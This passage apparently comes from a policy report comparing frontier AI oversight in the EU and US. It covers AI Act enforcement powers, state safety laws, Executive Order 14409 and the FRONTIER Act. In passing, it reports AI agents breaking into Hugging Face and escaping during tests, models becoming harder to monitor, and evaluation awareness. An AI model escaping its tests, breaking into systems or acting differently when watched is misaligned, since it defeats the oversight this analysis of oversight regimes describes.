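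Competition law is another obstacle. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A shared method for testing models should be much easier to defend than an agreement to delay them, especially if any company can use it. But a standard for when a company must stop development is closer to what the subscribers object to.

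The United States combines self-regulation with government oversight for stockbrokers. They fund and belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. A similar body for AI could keep the industry's speed and expertise while a public authority checked that the standards were strict enough. That authority would still need enough experts to recognise a weak standard.

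### An international inspectorate

National regulators worry that strict rules will push development to other countries. An international inspectorate could reduce this worry by checking developers everywhere against the same rules. Finland and Norway have launched an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports. Canada has separately proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which civil society groups and researchers urged European leaders to back, as Uuk reports.

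The usual template for an AI oversight body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Training a frontier model would be easier to monitor than nuclear material, because it takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Finished models would be much harder to monitor, because a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Inspectors could therefore verify large training runs more confidently than they could confirm that nobody had copied a model.

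The greatest weakness of oversight bodies is their lack of power. Nuclear inspectors depend on governments agreeing to admit them, and North Korea expelled them in 2002. An AI inspectorate could do little without the cooperation of the United States and China. Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation. The EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will make an agreement more likely, but von der Leyen expects talks with Congress to take time.

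Countries that already agree could start with a body that compares test results and investigates incidents across borders. Government institutes can already compare results through the International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, though it has no right to inspect anyone. A small joint investigation team would be a more useful addition, because a national regulator may have no authority over companies abroad that hold the evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used other organisations' services.

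## How the EU AI Act makes the safeguards binding

The EU's AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent, unlike its British and American counterparts. It gained this power on 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect. But the Code of Practice contains nearly all the detail of what developers must do, and companies don't have to sign it.

### A binding law and a voluntary code

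Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, contains four duties:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
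- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A developer can show that it meets these duties by following either the Code or a harmonised standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Otherwise it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. Only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission would need evidence to conclude that a company following the standard had broken the law.

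Signing the Code mainly makes supervision more predictable. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. It must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has to make its own case that it complies with the Act. The guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. Meta hasn't signed any of the Code, and xAI hasn't signed the chapters on transparency and copyright.

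The Code is not law, so the Commission can't fine a signatory just for breaking it. If a signatory released a model without the outside testing that the Code requires, and had no valid exemption, the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached Article 55, for instance because its evaluation fell short of the state of the art. The company could answer that Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers. But it could no longer cite the Code as evidence of compliance on that point, and would have to defend its own method, as Meta does.

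### From a first question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Office can also open a structured dialogue before it makes a formal request. Ahead of an evaluation, this dialogue covers the provider's internal tests, safeguards and other procedures for reducing risk.

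| Formal power | When the Commission can use it | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check compliance | Hand over its documentation and any other necessary information by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model |
| Required measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
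| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, once the developer has had a chance to respond | Pay |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. Under *Article 92* of the Commission's consolidated text, the Office can investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information, though it must consult the AI Board. The Commission can also fine a provider without first evaluating its model.

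A developer can be fined separately for obstruction, which includes ignoring a request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or not carrying out a required measure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) cites a lawyer who says that a refusal is itself a ground for a fine. This matters because a refusal is much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

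The maximum fine under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover, while 3% would be only €6 million.

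The actual fine must be proportionate and depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. For a large developer, even the maximum equals only about 11 days of the previous year's revenue. If the developer in the example gained €1 billion in sales by skipping a test and releasing its model early, it could pay the maximum and still be €400 million ahead. An order to withdraw the model from the EU market is probably the stronger deterrent because it could cost the developer much more.

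Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which in EU competition law build up for each day a company refuses to comply. But the article does not set a rate for them or expressly authorize the Commission to impose them.

### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 says only that the Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August. The Commission may ask for:

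- Access through an interface, or from inside the company.
- The source code and the model's weights.
- The infrastructure that hosts the model.
- The ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using the model.

The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. Amodei and Altman have offered similar access voluntarily, but the Commission can require it from any provider the Act covers and set the deadline. It can also specify how fast the model must respond and how many queries the developer's servers must handle, so a developer couldn't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

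Being able to change the system's state would be especially useful for studying evaluation awareness, because an evaluator can't use an ordinary chat interface to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested.

The regulation also lets the Commission make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This stops the developer from saving the test questions, which addresses the evaluator's side of the mutual privacy problem. But developers also use logs to detect model theft, so a careful evaluator would first agree with the developer on another way to protect the weights.

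Access must also be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can use ordinary queries to test whether a model refuses questions about weapons, so it would struggle to justify demanding the model's weights for that. The regulation's rules on access cover the model and the systems around it, so the Commission would have to ask for documents under Article 91 to learn whether managers had overruled the safety team.

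### How the Commission appoints experts

The AI Office can bring in independent experts to carry out an evaluation. The Commission normally chooses them through a public call and may keep a standing list of experts it can appoint without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use the EU's procurement procedures.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months with any AI provider, including those not under evaluation. METR and Apollo Research have both worked under agreements with frontier developers in 2026, and these agreements could count against them. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude experts with such contracts, and the Commission decides how much dependence is acceptable.

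The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. It may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change or who fails to protect confidential information.

### The developer's rights of defence

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to send a written response of no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

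After receiving the findings, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. The developer then gets every document the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, but may not pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. Neither the developer nor these outside advisers can see the internal papers of the Commission and the Scientific Panel.

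The developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase gives the developer some reason to hesitate before appealing.

These procedures take months, but the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can even stop a developer from putting a model on the market, which is the closest the EU rules come to a power to block a release. The Commission must first find *prima facie* (at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

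The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time in court. If a breach ended on 13 July 2026 and the Commission sent a request that October, it would have until October 2031. Further steps could extend the deadline to July 2036 at the latest.

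### Enforcement since August 2026

Before the AI Office could compel the largest companies to share information, it had found it hard to get. An official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Stan reports that the EU waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

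The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- How do they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model?
- How much access do they give outside evaluators?
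- What do they do with safety recommendations from outsiders?
- How do they monitor the use of a model after release?

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law distinguishes simple requests, which a company can decline without a penalty, from formal decisions, which it can't. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction, but the Commission seems to be following a similar practice. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't respond, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

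The Commission hardened its tone as more incidents became public. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

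dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their models. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. In November the Commission asked for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

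In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

After four months, the Commission has used only the mildest of its formal powers against the two companies. That is not especially slow for an EU investigation, and the questions cover the right subjects. But the companies themselves write the answers. Civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made this criticism of the whole system in an open letter to EU leaders. They want the Commission to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, and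 to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary. An evaluation of a released model under Article 92 would be a good start, because the Office could compare its own results with the developer's report.

The Commission would face another obstacle in fining companies for the summer's incidents. The break-ins happened before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August, so the companies could argue that the Commission can't punish them for that conduct, even though the duties in Article 55 already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after that date, such as an uncorrected, inadequate risk assessment, or over a company's misleading answer to a Commission request.

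### The Act doesn't require outside evaluation

Article 55 requires developers to test their models but doesn't specify who must do it. Recital 114, which explains the duty, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. Appendix 3.5 of the Code makes outside testing the default, so it is a firm expectation only for signatories.

A developer outside the Code could therefore rely on its own staff and argue that their tests reflect the state of the art. The Commission could disagree, and the argument gets weaker as outside testing becomes normal among the leading companies. The outcome depends on how the Commission, and eventually a court, interprets the general phrase "state of the art".

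The Commission can fill the gap in individual cases by ordering its own evaluation. With about 40 safety staff, the AI Office can't do this for every new model. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the current number. Until then, the Office will have to rely mostly on tests that developers run or commission.

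### Whether the Act reaches models inside a company

The Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Whether the Act covers a model that a company keeps in-house therefore depends on what the company does with it.

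| Model | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| On sale in the EU, and also used by the developer's own staff | Yes |
| Unreleased, but used in the developer's regular operations | Probably |
| Unreleased, and used only in research or tests | Disputed |

For regular operations, the Commission relies on Recital 97. It explains in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a provider also places a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights doesn't cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, a frontier model that writes a company's software every day would probably fall under the Act. But a recital helps to interpret a law and can't create a duty by itself, so a court might not read the Act as broadly.

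The Act is harder to apply to research and testing. Article 2(8) expressly exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers argue this exemption covers the summer's incidents because both happened during tests. The article's wording supports them. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe the agents' accidental escape into the real world.

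The Commission has arguments too. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the duties for a commercial product might extend to a research prototype from the same run.

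The exemption covers only testing before release, so the Commission's clearest case concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the courts accept the lawyers' reading, a developer could avoid the EU's safety duties for its most capable research models by keeping them off the market.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems are a separate category that includes certain systems used in hiring and education. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission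 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The delay did not apply to frontier models. Lawfare noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93, and those powers took effect on schedule. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), but the original Act already set that deadline. It matters little at the frontier because most of the leading models came out after the 2025 cutoff.

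### How the duties could become stronger

The EU can change the rules in several ways, and the quicker ones tend to bind developers less firmly.

| Route | Who decides | What it could add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the Code | Independent experts draft it and the Commission assesses it | Fewer exemptions from outside testing; reports of near misses; embedded assessments | Companies can refuse to sign |
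| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Exact test methods | Slow to write; companies can use other means |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | A new compute threshold; more detailed documentation | It can't create an essentially new duty |
| Scheduled review | The Commission | A case for more powers and staff | It changes nothing by itself |
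| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and the member states, on a proposal from the Commission | Compulsory outside evaluation; clear rules for internal use | It needs broad political support |

Revising the Code is the obvious way to strengthen outside testing soon. A revision could also add the outside review of risk management that Soder and Oueslati wanted. The AI Office has already asked experts for input on embedded evaluations in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, and it could use their advice for a revision or for its own evaluations under Article 92. Industry resisted outside assessment when experts drafted the first version, and a much stricter Code might lead some signatories to leave. They would still have to comply with Article 55, but the Office would have to examine each company's alternative means of compliance separately, with the same small staff.

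A harmonised standard would give companies more legal certainty than the Code, and could specify details such as how much effort testers must put into elicitation. But the EU's experience with its rules for high-risk systems is discouraging. The Commission proposed to make their start date depend on whether standards were ready, and the rules are now more than a year late. Models change even faster than the products those standards cover, so a standard would work better for stable matters, such as how to document a test or protect model weights, than for the tests themselves.

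**Delegated acts** let the Commission change technical parts of the law without a full legislative procedure. It can adjust the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the list of documents that providers must keep. It could, for example, require every developer to record who tested a model, for how long and with what access. Developers would still not have to hire outside evaluators, but the AI Office would immediately see which ones hadn't. The Commission can also use this power to narrow the rules, for instance by raising the threshold as the Code's drafters requested.

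As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. Because the Commission would be assessing part of itself, outside evidence such as Pour Demain's staffing estimate will be important. Two more years is also a long wait in this field, where the whole dispute over escaped agents arose within a few months.

**Amending the Act** is the only one of these routes that could require outside evaluation of every frontier model or clearly cover internal research. Hungary's proposal for resident supervisors would almost certainly need an amendment too. Members of Parliament such as Axel Voss might support stricter duties, but the commissioners were undecided in September and the US government would probably object.

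The Omnibus showed that the EU can amend the Act in less than a year when governments want to. But reopening the Act to add stricter duties would be risky, because others would like to weaken it, and most of the Omnibus's changes to the timetable gave companies more time.

The courts could settle the question of internal use without an amendment. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents and the company appeals, judges will have to decide how far the research exemption extends. A clear ruling would bind every developer, but getting one would probably take years, and the Commission might lose.

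## How US law treats the same safeguards

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier models come from the states. Federal officials test a model only if its developer agrees. California's law is in force, New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and a bill in Congress could replace much of all three laws.

### One template in three states

California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed this today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts small companies, but it would also exempt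 a well-funded laboratory that trained a dangerous model before it had a product to sell.

Under SB 53, a large developer must:

- Publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, protecting model weights, using outside assessors and responding to incidents.
- Publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new frontier model by the day of release, and state how far outsiders took part.
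- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so one that promises a test and then skips it has broken the law. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can't fine a company merely for breaking the Code of Practice. However, SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what developers must promise in their frameworks. A developer that set its cyber tier at 60% success on a well-defended network, as in the earlier example, could comply as easily as one that set it at 10%.

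The summaries of internal risk cover models that a company never releases, which the EU Act may not cover. But the summaries depend on the company's own assessments, so a danger that nobody assessed won't appear in them.

New York's RAISE Act originally barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature dropped the ban in later amendments and adopted most of California's template. Large developers will also have to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

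Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the other two states' laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 adds the yearly audit and stronger internal channels for whistleblowers, and stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

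All three laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models. The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. New York has the same maximums. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

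### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law every year. The developer must also publish a redacted report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees the audit requirement as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work as intended.

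Unlike an evaluator, this auditor doesn't need to run the model. Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of outside red-teaming before each release, followed by the chief risk officer's approval. The auditor would look for the red team's contract and logs, and ask whether the officer could have refused in practice. Even if the developer passed the audit, an evaluator might still find a dangerous ability in its model.

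The Illinois audit is also narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose, which would compare a company's practices with the best in the industry as well as with the law and its own policies. Without the industry comparison, a developer with a weak framework could pass the Illinois audit every year.

Much will depend on how strictly the state interprets "independent". At the least, the word should exclude an auditor that owns part of the developer or whose fee depends on the result. Congress's FRONTIER Act, described below, bars both kinds of auditor from a similar audit. But these exclusions wouldn't clearly cover a firm such as Accenture, which is both Anthropic's paid evaluator and one of its largest customers. They also wouldn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor that criticized it the year before.

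The law takes effect in two stages. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the framework duty and the audit both begin in the second. The first auditors should still have frameworks to check, because California already requires the largest developers to publish them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier version, which would have given the government 90 days to review a model instead of 30. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up the review within 60 days. It works as follows:

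1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
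5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

Each step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order the Trump administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was already running such tests by agreement.

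The order covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The state laws cover both dangers. A full 30-day review would also be a substantial delay, since it would have taken more than a third of the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes, and for lacking public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This seems workable, and it would give the government a second opinion without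 revealing the classified tests.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been finished on time. The official said industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

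In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the framework's preview.

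A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass or fail them, which is a good reason to keep them secret. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify, because publishing who can apply, how long a review takes and how the government protects a company's secrets wouldn't help anyone cheat.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a week before its release, so the arrangement evidently didn't stop OpenAI from sharing that model. Whether the review works like a licence depends on what happens to a company that declines it, which outsiders can't judge while the terms are secret.

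The White House added further voluntary commitments in the accord of 29 September, in which six companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

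An auditor under the accord would therefore examine how a model behaves, which is closer to an evaluation than to the Illinois compliance audit. In December, the same six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, a year before Illinois requires it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could turn several of these promises into law. On 23 July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two committees the same day. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

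The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require two kinds of outside check. The table compares these checks using the bill's text.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
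| Main question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Who does it | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An organisation licensed by the Under Secretary |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted version within 30 days | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted version |

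The verifier's question is more useful because a developer could no longer pass just by keeping modest promises. Sending the report to the regulator and the developer at the same time also deals with a problem with today's embedded assessments, where companies can ask for changes before anyone else sees the findings.

Developers would still choose their verifier, but the bill would give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. In return, licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. California's failed SB 813 would have given the legal protection to the developer instead.

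The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is surprisingly loose, since it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, the model passes as long as

*p* × $1 trillion < $200 billion

or *p* < 20%. Few people would accept a one-in-five chance of such a disaster. The standard also becomes more lenient as a model becomes more useful, and the developer would be the main source of estimates of its benefits. A fixed limit on the probability of a catastrophe would be safer, though nobody can yet measure that probability well.

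The bill would require reports on a wider range of incidents than the state laws do. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours.

It would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law has an equivalent. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, over three times Illinois's highest fine.

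The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the verification rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those developers might not need a verifier until mid-2028.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Proposals to do this for AI have met strong resistance. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

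Obernolte and Trahan tried again in June 2026 with a draft Great American AI Act. It would restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper (2026) thought the wording could override all three states' frontier laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws so broadly.

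The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft and has a narrower override. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. It is unclear whether "new" would spare existing laws, but Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The summary gives no end date for the override.

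Supporters of a single federal law want to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. Levi and colleagues also call the state laws a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging. For frontier models, Davis Wright Tremaine's description seems more accurate. A developer can write one framework for all three states, and the main extra work is reporting to different offices and arranging the Illinois audit. The patchwork argument would be stronger if other states passed laws with different definitions.

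As written, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws it would replace. It covers more companies, adds verification and the emergency power, and lets state attorneys general sue under it. The better objection is that it could leave a gap. Most of the bill's duties for large developers begin a year after it becomes law, so California's rules could lapse before the federal ones replaced them if the override took effect at once. States would also lose the ability to go further later, as Illinois did with its audit. Congress could prevent the gap by delaying the override until the federal duties are in force, and could let states go further by making the federal rules a minimum.

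The administration has also challenged state AI laws in court. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law has little to do with frontier safety, but a ruling against it could encourage similar challenges to state laws on frontier AI.

### The laws side by side

The federal column covers the June order and the September accord, because the FRONTIER Act is only a bill.

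| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | Federal scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audit January 2028 | June 2026 |
| Risk management | Required; details in the Code | Published framework, which the developer must follow | As in California | As in California | Companies promise internal controls |
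| Outside evaluation | Default for Code signatories | Developer discloses its use of outsiders | As in California | As in California | Government cyber tests, if the developer agrees |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yearly | Companies promise to hire auditors |
| Incident reports | Required | Required | Required | Required | No duty |
| Plan for failures | Incident response and safeguards under the Code | Incident response in the framework | As in California | As in California | No duty |
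| Public body | AI Office can inspect models and withdraw them | Emergency office receives reports; attorney general sues | Financial Services office receives reports; attorney general sues | Emergency agency and attorney general receive reports; attorney general sues | NSA decides which models are covered; no power to stop one |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

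None of these laws requires every frontier developer to have outsiders test its models. Illinois requires an outside audit but not an outside evaluation, whereas the EU's Code does roughly the reverse.

### The case for voluntary cooperation

The Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, and the vice president praised this policy when the White House presented the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Speed is the best argument for this approach. Agencies designed the federal review in 60 days, while the Illinois audit starts almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. Officials can also change a voluntary test as soon as newer models make it outdated, without waiting for a legislature.

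Companies may also be more candid with officials who can't punish them, and some findings are too dangerous to put in a public filing. No law on frontier models required Anthropic and OpenAI to tell the government about the cryptographic weaknesses they had found, and the risk of a fine or lawsuit might have made them consult their lawyers first.

But this cooperation depends on the company's interests matching the public's. They matched fairly well over cryptography, because the companies rely on the same encryption as everyone else, but they match much less well when a test suggests that a profitable model should stay off the market. The government's interests can also conflict with the public's. The Straits Times notes that people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest individual donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump committee. These donations make a secret, voluntary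 review harder to trust, though they don't show that any official has gone easy on a company.

### The case for binding duties

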